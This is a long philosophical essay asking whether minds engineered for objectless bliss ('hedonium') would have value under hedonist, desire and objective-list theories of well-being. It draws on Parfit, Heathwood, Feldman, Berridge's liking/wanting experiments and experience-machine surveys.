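Pallies and Dietz, in *The Dilemma for Attitude Theories of Pleasure*, ask whether the attitude that makes an experience pleasant must come with a certain feeling. If it need not, two people could have exactly the same experiences and get completely different amounts of pleasure. In their example, Bob is fired, walks home in freezing rain, breaks a toe, is left by his girlfriend and cries himself to sleep. Twin Bob's day feels exactly the same, down to the self-belittling thoughts, but he has the opposite attitudes. Attitude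 theorists who don't require a feeling must allow that Twin Bob's day could be extremely pleasant, which Pallies and Dietz find almost impossible to understand.

An attitude theorist might answer that opposite attitudes would affect what Twin Bob thought and noticed, and so change how his day felt. Pallies and Dietz reply that this makes the case unlikely but still possible. To rule the case out, the theorist must say that the attitude always brings some feeling. But then all pleasures have a feeling from a certain range, as felt-quality theorists say, and the attitude theorist can no longer object that pleasures feel too different.

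Their dilemma also applies to hedonium. If the attitude need not come with any feeling, a civilization could build two machines with identical experiences, only one of which held all the value in the universe. It is hard to believe that a hedonist should care about that difference. If the attitude and the feeling always occur together, objectless bliss is impossible, because any mind that felt that way would also have the attitude. The builder would then get the attitude without having to design it, and the attitude theorist would have no objection.

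Bramble argues that feelings can be good or bad even when the person has no attitude toward them. He borrows an everyday example from the philosopher Daniel Haybron, in which someone stops noticing the whine of a faulty refrigerator. When the whine stops, he realizes that he has a headache and that the noise had been spoiling his experience. Bramble infers that the noise was unpleasant while it went unnoticed, although nobody can dislike an experience he is entirely unaware of. An attitude theorist could answer that the noise only caused other feelings that the man did dislike, such as the headache, so the example counts against attitude theories but does not refute them.

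### What a builder would have to add

For hedonists who think that objectless bliss lacks pleasure, something quite small might supply it.

| Account of pleasure | Is objectless bliss a pleasure? | The least a builder must add |
|---|---|---|
| Felt quality | Yes | Nothing, or some sensation that can have the pleasant tone |
| Feldman's attitude | No | A represented state of affairs, the belief that it obtains, and being pleased about it |
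| Heathwood's desire | No | Direct acquaintance with the sensation, and a desire for it for its own sake |

The simplest object for Feldman's attitude is probably the fact that a certain sensation is occurring. Even this requires a mind that can represent facts, and perhaps represent itself as the one having the sensation. Katz thinks this is too demanding, because babies and puppies enjoy things but may be unable to do either. Heathwood requires less, and he sees no reason to doubt that the animals we think capable of pleasure, such as rats, also have desires.

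Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider what would count as pleasure in an artificial mind. On one proposal, a system has a pleasurable experience when it represents the world as being some way and desires to have that representation. Timothy Schroeder holds instead that pleasure represents an overall increase in how far one's desires are satisfied. Katz points out that Schroeder's account does not require the desires to exist, so hedonium might represent an increase in desire satisfaction without having any desires.

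Nobody knows how many resources it would take to add an attitude to each blissful moment. If it increased the resources needed per moment by 5 percent, the same resources would produce about 95 percent as many moments. A felt-quality hedonist would consider the addition a small waste. An attitudinal hedonist would think that bliss without the attitude isn't pleasure, so all the resources used to produce it would be wasted.

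### Bliss that takes itself as its object

A defender of objectless bliss might say that the bliss is about itself, which could mean that the mind likes or wants the way it feels. Heathwood's account allows this without circularity, because the feeling has its own character whether or not anybody wants it. But a mind that wants its feeling has a desire, so it is no longer in the state described at the start.

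The claim could also mean that the mind is pleased only about its own pleasure. On Feldman's account, pleasure consists in being pleased about some state of affairs. Here the only state of affairs is that same pleasure, so the attitude is empty.

Dietz (2021), in *How to Use the Paradox of Hedonism*, develops a related problem from Joseph Butler's 1726 suggestion that pleasure comes from satisfying desires. If Butler was right, someone who wants only pleasure cannot get it, because she has no other desire to satisfy. Dietz thinks sophisticated forms of hedonism can escape the objection he builds on this. Someone designing minds could avoid the problem more simply, by making minds that want a sensation of warmth for its own sake and never think about pleasure.

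The self-direction might instead be part of the feeling. Some medieval philosophers thought that an act of loving could include a love of that very act. Stern (2016), in *Pleasure, suffering and the experience of value*, argues that pleasant experiences are pleasant because we experience them as good. If experiencing something as good requires judging it to be good, objectless bliss doesn't qualify, because a mind with no thoughts cannot make judgments. If the experience only has to strike its subject as good, the bliss may well qualify, but Stern's view is then hard to distinguish from the claim that pleasures feel good.

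### Moods and contemplative states

People often seem to feel pleasure that isn't about anything. Someone can wake up in a good mood, or enjoy a daydream or a nap, and be unable to name anything she is pleased about. Psychologists generally accept that good moods often lack an object. James Russell treats an objectless good feeling, which he calls core affect, as the basis of more complex emotions.

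Katz also describes experiments in which people liked a drink more after being shown a smiling face they did not consciously see. Their brains apparently reacted positively to the face and then attached that reaction to the drink, which suggests that the brain can process a positive reaction separately from its object. But the people were not aware of the reaction either, so the experiments are weaker evidence for a conscious pleasure that is about nothing.

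Feldman could say that a good mood is about something the person hasn't noticed, such as her life as a whole. Katz replies that we cannot simply assume this, and that a feeling that is about nothing and is hard to examine would explain the mood at least as well. Moods are a serious problem for Feldman because his theory requires every pleasure to be about some state of affairs. They are less of a problem for Heathwood, because a person in a good mood may well want to feel as she does, even if she is pleased about nothing else.

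A cheerful person also has plenty of other thoughts and desires, which the blissful mind lacks. Katz suggests that pleasure might be a stance of welcoming whatever comes, which a mind can have before anything comes. If the stance is a feeling, hedonium could have it, but if it is a readiness to enjoy things, a mind that could never encounter anything probably would not have it.

Contemplative states come closer to the test case, since meditators sometimes describe bliss without thoughts or objects. But they describe it afterward, and they might not remember a faint wish for the feeling to be there. Attitudinal hedonists can also reinterpret such calm. Feldman holds that someone feeling the tranquil pleasure Epicurus praised is pleased about the absence of pain and disturbance. Katz answers that this absence may just allow an objectless pleasure to appear. If the meditators' reports are accurate,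 they count against both Feldman and Heathwood, but an attitudinal hedonist would question their accuracy.

### The attitudinal hedonist's best future

An attitudinal hedonist would not fill the universe with objectless bliss, but might fill it with something very similar. On the basic form of Feldman's theory, a pleasure's value depends only on its intensity and duration, not on what the pleasure is about. A builder would therefore choose the object that took the fewest resources to represent. The best future could consist of countless copies of a mind ecstatic that it feels warm. This future would be a monoculture, a world made up almost wholly of copies of one kind of life or experience.

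Feldman also develops versions that adjust a pleasure's value according to its object. In one, a pleasure counts for more if its object is true. This lowers the value of a life spent happily deceived, but it hardly affects hedonium, because a mind that is pleased to feel warm is right that it feels warm.

Adjusting the value of pleasure for whether its object deserves it could change more. Suppose a mind delighted by warmth uses 1 unit of resources, a mind equally delighted by an elegant proof uses 5, and each has 10 units of pleasure. Without the adjustment, warmth yields 10 units of value per unit of resources and the proof yields 2. If delight in warmth counts for a tenth of its unadjusted value, warmth yields only 1, and the builder should switch to the proof. The universe would then contain minds that understood something, but they could all be admiring the same proof.

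The worthiest object of pleasure might be a flourishing society rather than a proof. Attitudinal pleasure can be about distant things, as when we are pleased by other people's successes, so a civilization could preserve one such society and build trillions of minds to be pleased about it. Each mind would have to represent enough of the society to appreciate it, which might take a lot of resources. Only the society would contain much variety, since the minds would be nearly identical.

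Feldman also considers rewarding variety within a life, but rejects the idea. If sameness bores someone, the boredom already counts against her life under hedonism. If it doesn't, he thinks critics are judging her life from the outside instead of imagining what it is like to live it. Even a hedonist who rewarded variety within a life could copy a single varied life across the universe.

Feldman does not adopt the adjustment for worthy objects because he suspects that people who want it are projecting their own tastes onto others. When he evaluates whole worlds, he does adjust the value of pleasures for whether their subjects deserve them, but identical minds with identical histories would presumably be equally deserving. Katz objects that the adjusted theories give up hedonism's guiding idea, that more pleasure always makes a life better. Rachels keeps that idea and denies that pleasures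 lose value when they are undeserved or have bad objects. Many hedonists would refuse the adjustment for worthy objects, which leads furthest from ordinary hedonium. Even that adjustment gives no reason to think that a second copy of a pleased mind is worth less than the first.

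## Desire theories and pleasure that nobody wants

Hedonists disagree about whether objectless bliss is a pleasure. Desire theorists don't need to settle this, because they ask whether the blissful mind gets what it wants, and it doesn't want anything. Fanciullo (2020), in *Reviving Hedonism*, calls a theory subjectivist if it makes what is good for a subject depend entirely on the subject's own attitudes. Many people find subjectivism attractive because it seems odd that something could benefit a person who has no interest in it. The same thought counts against objectless bliss, because a mind without attitudes has no interest in its own bliss.

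### Which desires count

The simplest desire theory counts every desire a subject actually has. In the version that Parfit calls summative, each satisfied desire adds to the subject's well-being and each frustrated desire subtracts from it, in proportion to its strength:

*W* = (total strength of satisfied desires) − (total strength of frustrated desires).

A blissful mind that wants nothing has no satisfied or frustrated desires to count, so its *W* is 0. On the total view, a universe of such minds is therefore worth exactly as much as an empty one. The theory still implies that such a mind is better off than many ordinary people, such as a woman whose satisfied desires add up to 90 and whose frustrated ones add up to 100, for a score of −10.

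What Parfit calls the Success Theory counts only desires about one's own life, and what he calls Preference-Hedonism counts only preferences about one's own experience. Neither restriction changes what a desire theory implies for a mind without desires. Parfit illustrates Preference-Hedonism with Sigmund Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric. On this theory, the torment was better for him because he preferred it, and euphoria that nobody prefers has no value, however good it feels.

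Informed-desire theories count what a subject would want if she knew the relevant facts. Sidgwick considered a version on which a person's good is what he would now desire if he foresaw and vividly imagined the results of every course open to him. A blissful mind can't take in facts, so to apply the theory we would have to imagine a cleverer one. Facts alone might not make that mind want anything, because it has no desires for them to redirect. If we also gave it desires, it might want its bliss to continue, or it might want company and something to do, so the verdict would depend on which desires we gave it.

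Global desire theories count only preferences about one's whole life, or about some part of it considered as a whole. The blissful mind has no such preferences, so these theories also assign it no well-being. But mice and newborn babies presumably lack such preferences too, and most people think they can be well or badly off. A defender of bliss can therefore treat this result as a fault in the theory.

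*The Desire Machine*, a paper about altering people's desires, remarks that it would be better for a person with no desires to gain some. That fits the zero welfare that desire theories assign to a life without desires. But we probably imagine such a person as listless, so we may be reacting to the lack of joy.

### Animals that like what they do not seek

Neuroscientists have found something close to unwanted pleasure in animals. Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, and his colleagues use "liking" for an animal's measurable pleasure reaction to a reward, and "wanting" for the pull that rewards and the cues that predict them have on the animal. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* distinguishes this pull from ordinary wanting, which has a goal that a person could state.

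To measure "liking", researchers run a solution through a tube into a rat's mouth and count its reactions. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* explains why researchers don't rely on how much a rat eats. A rat has to approach food before eating it, so the amount eaten depends on motivation as well as pleasure.

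Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, recall that they once shared the common belief that the brain chemical dopamine produces pleasure. Berridge's group tested this by injecting rats with a toxin that destroys dopamine projections. Rats that lost 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and dorsal striatum, both reward regions, never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward. But they still showed normal "liking" when a sweet solution reached their mouths. They could also learn to show disgust at a sweet taste they had "liked" before, and a drug that doesn't act on dopamine increased their "liking" of another sweet taste.

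Other researchers studied mice genetically engineered to lack dopamine. According to *Dopamine in the Brain*, these mice could learn where to find food in a T-shaped maze if they first had caffeine to get them moving. They showed what they had learned on a later day, after a drug restored their dopamine. The researchers concluded that mice need dopamine to seek rewards but not to like them or learn about them.

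Extra dopamine increases seeking. Susana Peciña and colleagues studied mutant mice with about 70 percent more dopamine than normal in the gaps between their brain cells. The mice ate and drank more than ordinary mice and ran more directly down a runway to a sweet reward, but they showed no more "liking" for the taste of sugar. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* cites this work as evidence that "liking" and "wanting" are separate.

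Certain drugs do increase "liking" when injected into small patches of brain tissue that Berridge's group calls hedonic hotspots. Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, report a new one in a region at the base of the forebrain. They injected three drugs there on separate days and gave the rats a weak sugar solution 25 minutes later. Compared with the same rats' reactions after a dummy injection, "liking" rose to 173 percent with a drug that acts on opioid receptors, 183 percent with orexin and 198 percent with muscimol. In rats that received the opioid drug a millimeter or two to the side, "liking" fell to 61 percent.

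None of the drugs produced pleasure reactions before the sugar arrived. This fits Kagan's comparison of pleasantness with volume, but it is weak evidence because a rat may need something in its mouth before it licks its lips, regardless of what it feels.

### People who want what they do not like

People can at least say what they feel. Robinson and Berridge cite studies in which patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, gave normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes, even when they were apathetic about rewards. In *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism*, Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger (2018) gave volunteers naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors. The drug reduced their pleasure in erotic pictures more than in symbols of money. It also reduced activity in the brain's reward regions when the pictures appeared, but not while the volunteers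 were waiting for them.

People can also want something that gives them no pleasure. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users chose between a button that delivered a very low dose of cocaine and one that delivered salt water. They felt nothing from either and said both were worthless, but they still pressed the cocaine button more often.

These findings have changed how some neuroscientists interpret a well-known case. The psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in patients' brains and let some of them stimulate themselves. One man, known as B-19, pressed his button more than a thousand times in a three-hour session and protested when the staff took it away. Heath reported that the stimulation gave B-19 pleasure, and such implants came to be called pleasure electrodes. Berridge and the neuroscientist Morten Kringelbach suspect that the current mostly made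 him want to press again. They point out that the reports describe sexual arousal and an urge to continue but never quote him saying that it felt good. The records are too sparse to settle whether Berridge and Kringelbach are right. If they are, a builder who took eager button-pressing as a sign of bliss could fill a universe with beings that crave stimulation but get little pleasure from it.

### What the experiments leave open

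The experiments show that an animal can still have pleasure reactions when it has almost stopped pursuing anything. They do not show that the animal feels pleasure, since a rat might lick its lips without consciously enjoying anything. They also cannot show whether an unwanted pleasure is good for anyone, because a hedonist and a desire theorist could agree about every measurement and still disagree about whether the sugar benefited the rat.

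Neuroscientists also disagree about what dopamine does. *Putting desire on a budget* presents evidence that it governs how much effort an animal will make. When food is free, changing an animal's dopamine does not change which food it prefers, but when food takes work, more dopamine makes the animal work harder for its favorite. On this interpretation, a rat without dopamine might still prefer sugar to nothing but not make the effort to get it, in which case it would have lost something narrower than desire.

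A 2025 review, *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, treats the split between wanting and liking as an exception. Wanting normally follows how rewarding something is, and the two diverge mostly when drugs, addiction or experimenters interfere with dopamine. Murata and Berridge's own results suggest that the two systems are closely connected, since the opioid drug that increased "liking" also activated the ventral tegmental area, which supplies much of the dopamine behind "wanting". So an ordinary animal in great bliss would probably want more of it. This offers little reassurance to a desire theorist judging hedonium, because someone who designs minds can interfere with them as much as any experimenter.

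A designer would also have a motive to build minds that like without wanting. Berridge's review *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes the brain's "liking" circuits as small and fragile and its "wanting" circuits as large and robust. Animals need the large circuits because they have to find food and mates. Hedonium doesn't have to find anything, so a builder trying to get the most pleasure from each unit of resources might leave out the wanting circuits. The result could be a universe of minds that like their state and never seek it. If liking involves no desire, that universe has zero value under the simple desire theory.

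### Whether liking is already a desire

A desire theorist who dislikes that verdict can say that liking an experience is one way of wanting it, as Heathwood's account of sensory pleasure already suggests. *Which Desires Are Relevant To Well‐being?* (Heathwood 2019) distinguishes two senses of "want". In the behavioral sense, a person wants whatever she is disposed to try to get. In the other sense, she wants what she is genuinely attracted to, and Heathwood argues that only genuine attraction matters for well-being. The rats without dopamine had lost the disposition to get food, but they may still have been attracted to the taste in their mouths. If so, they had a satisfied desire, and so would an engineered mind that liked its bliss.

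This answer fits the experiments, but it is hard to say what result would have counted against it. A rat that licks its lips isn't trying to keep the sugar there, so its behavior doesn't reveal whether it is attracted to the taste or merely enjoys it. Better evidence comes from patients Parfit mentions, who say after taking certain drugs that their sensations are the same but no longer bother them. This suggests that pain is bad because of an attitude toward the sensation. But the attitude could be dislike rather than a desire for the sensation to stop, and Heathwood himself notes that Parfit later preferred to explain pleasure and pain by liking rather than desire.

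If liking is a desire, the desire theorist and the hedonist can both value hedonium that likes its own state, but they would still disagree about objectless bliss. A stricter desire theorist might not value even bliss that is liked. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* examines whether a person must know or believe that her desire is satisfied in order to benefit. If she must, anyone building hedonium has to give each mind a belief as well as a desire.

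### Parfit's addictive drug

If a builder makes minds that want their bliss and always get it, each of them scores above zero on the simple theory. Parfit's best-known case against adding up desires suggests that this score might be too high.

Derek Parfit imagines offering to inject you with an addictive drug. Every morning, you will wake with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful at first, but it becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. He will give you all the doses you need, and taking one feels neither good nor bad. The rest of your day goes on as before.

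Suppose the morning desire has a strength of 50 and your wish not to be an addict has a strength of 5. Each day adds 50 and subtracts 5, so after forty years the addiction has raised your total by about 657,000. A summative theory implies that Parfit has done you an enormous favor, which he finds implausible. He rejects ignoring desires that a person would rather not have, because someone in agony would rather not have the desire for her pain to stop, and that desire surely counts. He concludes that only global preferences should count. On that view, the injection makes your life worse, because you would prefer a life without the addiction.

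Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, doubts that the case is possible. It requires you to want the injection very much, know it is happening and still want it as it happens, all without pleasure. On Parfit's own account of pleasure, an experience you want in this way is pleasant. If the injections are pleasant, Heathwood sees little difference between Parfit supplying them and a friend introducing you to a healthy food that you come to crave and can always get. Calling it an addiction makes us assume something must be wrong.

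The research on "wanting" makes Parfit's case look more possible than Heathwood allows. The cocaine users worked for a drug and got it without feeling any pleasure. But unlike Parfit's addict, they did not know that they wanted it. Heathwood could also say that such an urge is not genuine attraction, so satisfying it adds nothing to a person's well-being. The summative theory would then avoid the counterexample, because it would leave the morning desires out of the sum.

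Parfit's other case is a choice between fifty superb years and an endless life barely worth living. If we add up satisfied desires, enough dull days outweigh the fifty years. Heathwood accepts this and defends it in steps. A life twice as long and 95 percent as good each year seems better than the original, and repeating the change seems to improve the life again. After 90 steps, each year is about 1 percent as good as at the start, but the total is roughly 10²⁵ times as large. Anyone who agrees with every step must either accept that the last life is best or deny that "better than" is transitive. Adding in this way also lets a vast number of faint satisfactions outweigh a rich life, and someone building minds that each need few resources would rely on that result.

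### A mind made to want its bliss

Parfit's addict has a preference about his life as a whole, and it goes against the drug. A mind that wants only to feel warm, and does feel warm, has no preference about its life as a whole. A global theory counts only such preferences, so the warmth adds nothing to the mind's welfare. But the builder can add a preference for a whole life of warmth. Such a life would then be good for the mind on a global theory, though the mind would take more resources to run because it would need to represent its life as a whole.

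The mind also lacks the earlier self that makes the drug case disturbing. Heathwood describes a case that does involve an earlier self. A billionaire offers to move you to a city you dislike, give you friends and a career that don't interest you, and supply a pill that will gradually make you want all of this and stop missing your old life. You would satisfy far more desires than if you stayed. Heathwood thinks you would be better off accepting, although he would refuse and does not think refusing is irrational.

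We could instead judge every possible life by the desires a person actually has. The new life then counts as terrible while she refuses it, but if she accepts, the new desires become her actual ones and the same life counts as better than the old. Heathwood finds this bizarre and possibly incoherent. If the offer were to turn a person into hedonium that wants its bliss, judging by actual desires would explain her horror only while she refused. We also could not use this approach to judge a mind built from scratch that never wanted anything else.

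In *The Desire Machine*, surgery makes a person want everything that actually happens. She is never frustrated again, but she sinks into lethargy. The paper rejects the idea that coherence among desires can explain what has gone wrong, partly because a person with no desires at all is perfectly coherent. It proposes that the benefit of satisfying a desire depends on how fitting the desire is, meaning how much its object is worth wanting. The patient wants every injustice in the world, and on this view satisfying those desires does her little or no good.

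This proposal counts much less against hedonium. A desire for bliss is hardly like a desire for injustice, and many people think bliss is worth wanting. The paper also allows that what is fitting to want may vary between subjects. For example, dog food is fitting for a dog to want but not for its owner. Perhaps warmth is fitting for a simple mind to want. A critic who denied that would need a view about which things are worth wanting, and would then be partway to an objective-list theory.

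### Cheap desires

A builder who cared only about satisfied desires would not need to produce bliss and could choose whichever desire took the fewest resources to create and satisfy. The philosopher Christoph Fehige imagines painting the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House red and giving Kate a pill that makes her wish it were red. It would take fewer resources to make Kate want the tree to be the color it already is.

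A theory that counts only desires about one's own life would rule out Kate's wish, but the builder could make minds that want to exist. The problem Dietz raises for wanting only pleasure also applies to wanting only satisfied desires, so the minds would need to want something else, however trivial.

If we add up desires across subjects, desire theory therefore favors a monoculture of its own. Suppose a person in the varied future uses a million units of resources and has 1,000 desires of strength 5. If she satisfies 700 of them and fails to satisfy 300, her total is (700 × 5) − (300 × 5) = 2,000. A mind with a single satisfied desire of strength 1 might use one unit. Her resources could then support a million such minds, for a total of 1,000,000, which is 500 times as much.

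The comparison assumes that we can measure the strength of desires in both kinds of mind on the same scale. We usually judge how strongly someone wants a thing by what she would give up for it, and a mind with one desire has nothing to give up. The simple mind's only desire might count as extremely strong if strength means the share of the mind's attention that the desire takes, but extremely weak if strength means the amount of mental activity behind it. A desire theorist could choose the second measure to avoid the monoculture, but she would need an independent reason for choosing it.

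Requiring genuine attraction would exclude machinery that merely behaves as if it had a goal, but not a simple mind that is truly attracted to warmth. Such a mind may need to feel something, and the satisfied desire that takes the fewest resources to produce might then be a desire for a pleasant sensation. In that case the desire theorist and the attitudinal hedonist would build almost the same universe.

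### Whether creating satisfied desires is good

The monoculture is valuable only if it is good to create a desire and then satisfy it. The philosopher Brian Barry suggested that a desire theorist could care about satisfying the desires people already have but be neutral about creating new ones to satisfy. On this view, Parfit's injections and Kate's pill benefit nobody.

Fehige defends the view by arguing that frustrating a desire is bad, but satisfying it is no better than never having had it. This gives the right answer about the pill, but it also implies that a life in which every desire was satisfied would be no better than never existing, and that a life with a single frustrated desire would be worse.

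Someone less pessimistic might count only the desires that will exist whatever we choose. In choosing between the two futures, she would consider the desires people now have about distant galaxies, for example, but not what the futures' inhabitants would want. But then she can't object to creating a mind that desperately wants relief and never gets it. If she also counts the desires that depend on her choice, but only when they are frustrated, she shares Fehige's pessimism about the people she creates.

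The table applies these rules to the earlier example, leaving out the desires of people who already exist.

| What counts | One person in the varied future | A million minds that want only warmth | Bliss that wants nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied desires minus frustrated ones | 2,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Frustrated desires only | −1,500 | 0 | 0 |
| Only desires that exist whichever future we choose | 0 | 0 | 0 |

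On Fehige's view, either kind of hedonium is better than the varied future because it contains no frustrated desires. An empty universe would be just as good, for the same reason.

Even without its pessimism, neutrality about new desires is hard to maintain. Suppose robots are already on their way to build minds that will want warmth. An engineer who can't stop the robots seems to have a reason, for the minds' sake, to make sure the heaters work. A theorist could say that the warmth counts as a benefit from the engineer's point of view but not from the point of view of whoever sent the robots. The value of a future would then depend on who was assessing it and when, so the total view would have no single sum to maximize.

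Ordinary life also gives us reasons to value new desires. Introducing a friend to a hobby she comes to love seems to benefit her, though she didn't want it before. Death seems to deprive a baby of a great deal, though the baby has no desires about growing up. If we explain these cases by the value of new satisfied desires, we need another objection to the minds that want only warmth. But if we deny that new satisfied desires are good, we also lose much of the case for the varied future, because its inhabitants' desires would also exist only because someone chose to create that future.

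## Objective-list theories and what the blissful lack

An objective-list theorist can value the varied future without relying on anyone's desires, because its inhabitants would understand the world, finish difficult projects and love one another. The minds in hedonium would have pleasure and perhaps nothing else on the list. How much worse that makes their future depends on whether the other goods matter apart from the pleasure they bring, and on how those goods combine with pleasure.

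### What each good requires of a mind

Bostrom's AI leaves out memory, perception and language to save resources, and most of the goods on the usual objective lists depend on these. Knowledge requires true beliefs and some reason for holding them, so a mind that represents nothing has no knowledge. Achievement requires reaching an aim through effort. Friendship requires two subjects who feel affection for each other and have enough memory to recognize each other. An autonomous being must understand more than one option and choose by its own values. To appreciate beauty, a mind must perceive or imagine something and respond to it.

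In *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, Fletcher (2013) proposes a list of six goods: achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. He points out that each partly consists of a favorable attitude, such as affection for a friend or commitment to an aim. This answers the common complaint that objective lists could imply a life was good for someone who cared about nothing in it. It also makes his list unusually hard for hedonium to satisfy. He thinks even pleasure requires a favorable attitude, so objectless bliss might contain none of the six goods.

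A builder could add small versions of the missing goods.

| Good | What a mind needs | A very small version |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A true belief and a reason for it | Knowing that it feels warm |
| Achievement | An aim, effort and success | Solving one easy puzzle |
| Friendship | Another mind and mutual affection | Two simple minds that like each other |
| Autonomy | Options and values to choose by | Choosing between two kinds of warmth |
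| Beauty | An object and a response to it | Hearing and admiring one chord |

Few people would think these additions made a life much better. An objective-list theorist can explain this by grading the goods, so that understanding physics counts for far more than knowing that one feels warm. Minds capable of the better versions of these goods would take more resources to run, so the builder could make fewer of them.

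Fletcher suggests deciding what belongs on the list by imagining two people whose lives contain the same goods, then adding something to one of them. If that person now seems better off, the addition probably belongs. If two minds are equally blissful but only one has a friend, the one with the friend may seem better off, but a hedonist will suspect that we are imagining the extra pleasure a friend would bring. A fairer test would give people all the experiences of friendship and achievement without the friends or the achievements.

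### Nozick's experience machine

Robert Nozick described such a test in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asked whether you would connect to a machine for the rest of your life. Neuropsychologists could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. In a later version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reproduces, friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines. Everyone may use one, so nobody has to stay disconnected to look after others, and users forget that they connected.

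Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug into the experience machine, and he offered three reasons. We want to do certain things, not only to have the experience of doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, but someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. The machine also confines us to a reality that people have made.

Most people care about reality, but that does not entail that reality is good for them, any more than the popularity of wealth makes it a mistake not to want wealth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, namely that so many people care about contact with reality because it is good for them. A hedonist can resist this argument by finding a better explanation of the refusals.

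People in the experience machine would still have memories, language and a sense of their own past, all of which hedonium lacks. Joe Carlsmith notes on his blog, Hands and Cities, that descriptions of the machine often leave open whether other conscious people share the simulated world. If they do, users could make real friends there. Someone who refuses the machine because it offers too little contact with reality has even more reason to reject hedonium, but someone who accepts the machine may do so only for its rich experiences.

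### Experiments on the machine

Dan Weijers put Nozick's question to 79 first-year students for *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), and 66 (84 percent) chose reality. About a third of those who chose reality seemed to ignore the terms of the case, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Others mentioned responsibilities to other people. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a 2018 study by Guido Löhr found similar failures of imagination in 46 percent of the philosophers who chose reality and 39 percent of the laypeople.

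Hedonists also blame status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. To test for it, Felipe De Brigard asked 72 American undergraduates in 2010 to imagine learning that they had been in an experience machine all along and could now leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54 percent of those told nothing about their real lives wanted to leave. When real life meant a maximum-security prison, only 13 percent (3 of 24) did. When it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50 percent did. De Brigard concluded that people value whatever life they are used to. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he says that risk aversion may also influence these choices.

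His results support the hedonist less than they seem to. In the reversed case, status quo bias favors staying in the machine, yet about half the students who were told nothing about their real lives would have given up everything familiar to return to them. We would expect the prison result even from people who value reality, since they may value freedom and comfort too. The philosopher Basil Smith suggests that the students who stayed wanted to keep their relationships. *Experience machine experiments* explains that this could be a rational choice rather than a bias. An objective-list theorist would welcome this explanation, because friendship is on her list.

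Weijers tried to remove status quo bias in both directions. In his case, a stranger named Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches, and had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. Of about 80 students asked what would be best for Boris, 55 percent chose the machine. That is about 40 percentage points more than chose it in Nozick's case, but Weijers attributes only 12 of those points to neutralizing the status quo, with another 12 due to having people choose for a stranger and 16 to removing other distractions.

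But the machine offered Boris a much happier life. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, changed the case so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of 81 people chose reality for him. Participants had no option to say the two lives were equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a serious flaw. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference, and that most of them said reality matters in itself. Even so, Boris gave up no happiness by living in reality, so someone who was almost sure that only pleasure matters would still have chosen it for him, in case she was wrong.

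Rowland suggests that many people accept what he calls pleasure-weighted non-hedonism. They think that reality is good for us but pleasure is better, so they choose reality when both offer equal happiness and the machine when it offers much more. This explains both his results and Weijers's. It should also worry opponents of hedonium, because a person can firmly reject hedonism and still think enough pleasure makes up for losing everything else.

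Two studies bear on whether people would accept pleasure with no simulated life around it. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, replaced the machine with a pill that produced good experiences, and acceptance rose from 29 to 53 percent. Unlike hedonium, the pill left people's perception of the world unchanged. Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, argues that Nozick's machine is a poor test of hedonism because its users might still pursue truth, beauty or philosophy. Her machine is much closer to hedonium because it gives everyone pure pleasure and nothing else. Only 5.3 percent of respondents thought this would be a good future to achieve.

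That is strong evidence that people dislike such a future, but it doesn't show why. Connecting everyone would end human society, which respondents might regret for reasons unrelated to anyone's well-being. People may also find pure pleasure so hard to imagine that they picture a stupor instead.

### Haydn and the oyster

Thought experiments that hold happiness equal can show that other goods count for something. Roger Crisp's best-known example, from his 1997 book on John Stuart Mill, tests whether any amount of pleasure could outweigh them. An angel offers a soul waiting in heaven a choice between two lives on Earth. It can be the composer Joseph Haydn, who will write wonderful music, enjoy success and good company, and die at 77, or an oyster whose only experience is a mild pleasure, like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath. When the soul asks for Haydn's life, the angel offers to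 make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes.

If Haydn averages 1,000 units of pleasure a year for 77 years and the oyster gets 1 unit a year, the oyster's total overtakes his after 77,000 years. A hedonist who adds up pleasure has to say that the soul should choose the oyster's life if it lasts longer than that. Many people would choose Haydn's however long the oyster lived, which suggests that his life contains something no amount of the oyster's pleasure can match.

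The example counts less directly against hedonium, because the oyster's pleasure is faint as well as isolated. We could instead imagine an oyster that feels the greatest possible bliss for a million years. Some people who turned down the original oyster's life would hesitate to turn down this one, probably because they had objected partly to the faintness of the pleasure. Someone who would reject the blissful life however long it lasted would have to think that Haydn's other goods outweigh any amount of any pleasure.

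Mill thought some pleasures are higher in quality, so that no quantity of a lower pleasure is worth as much. A hedonist who agrees with him can choose Haydn for his higher pleasures. But she has no objection to a universe of hedonium if it could contain those pleasures without the music.

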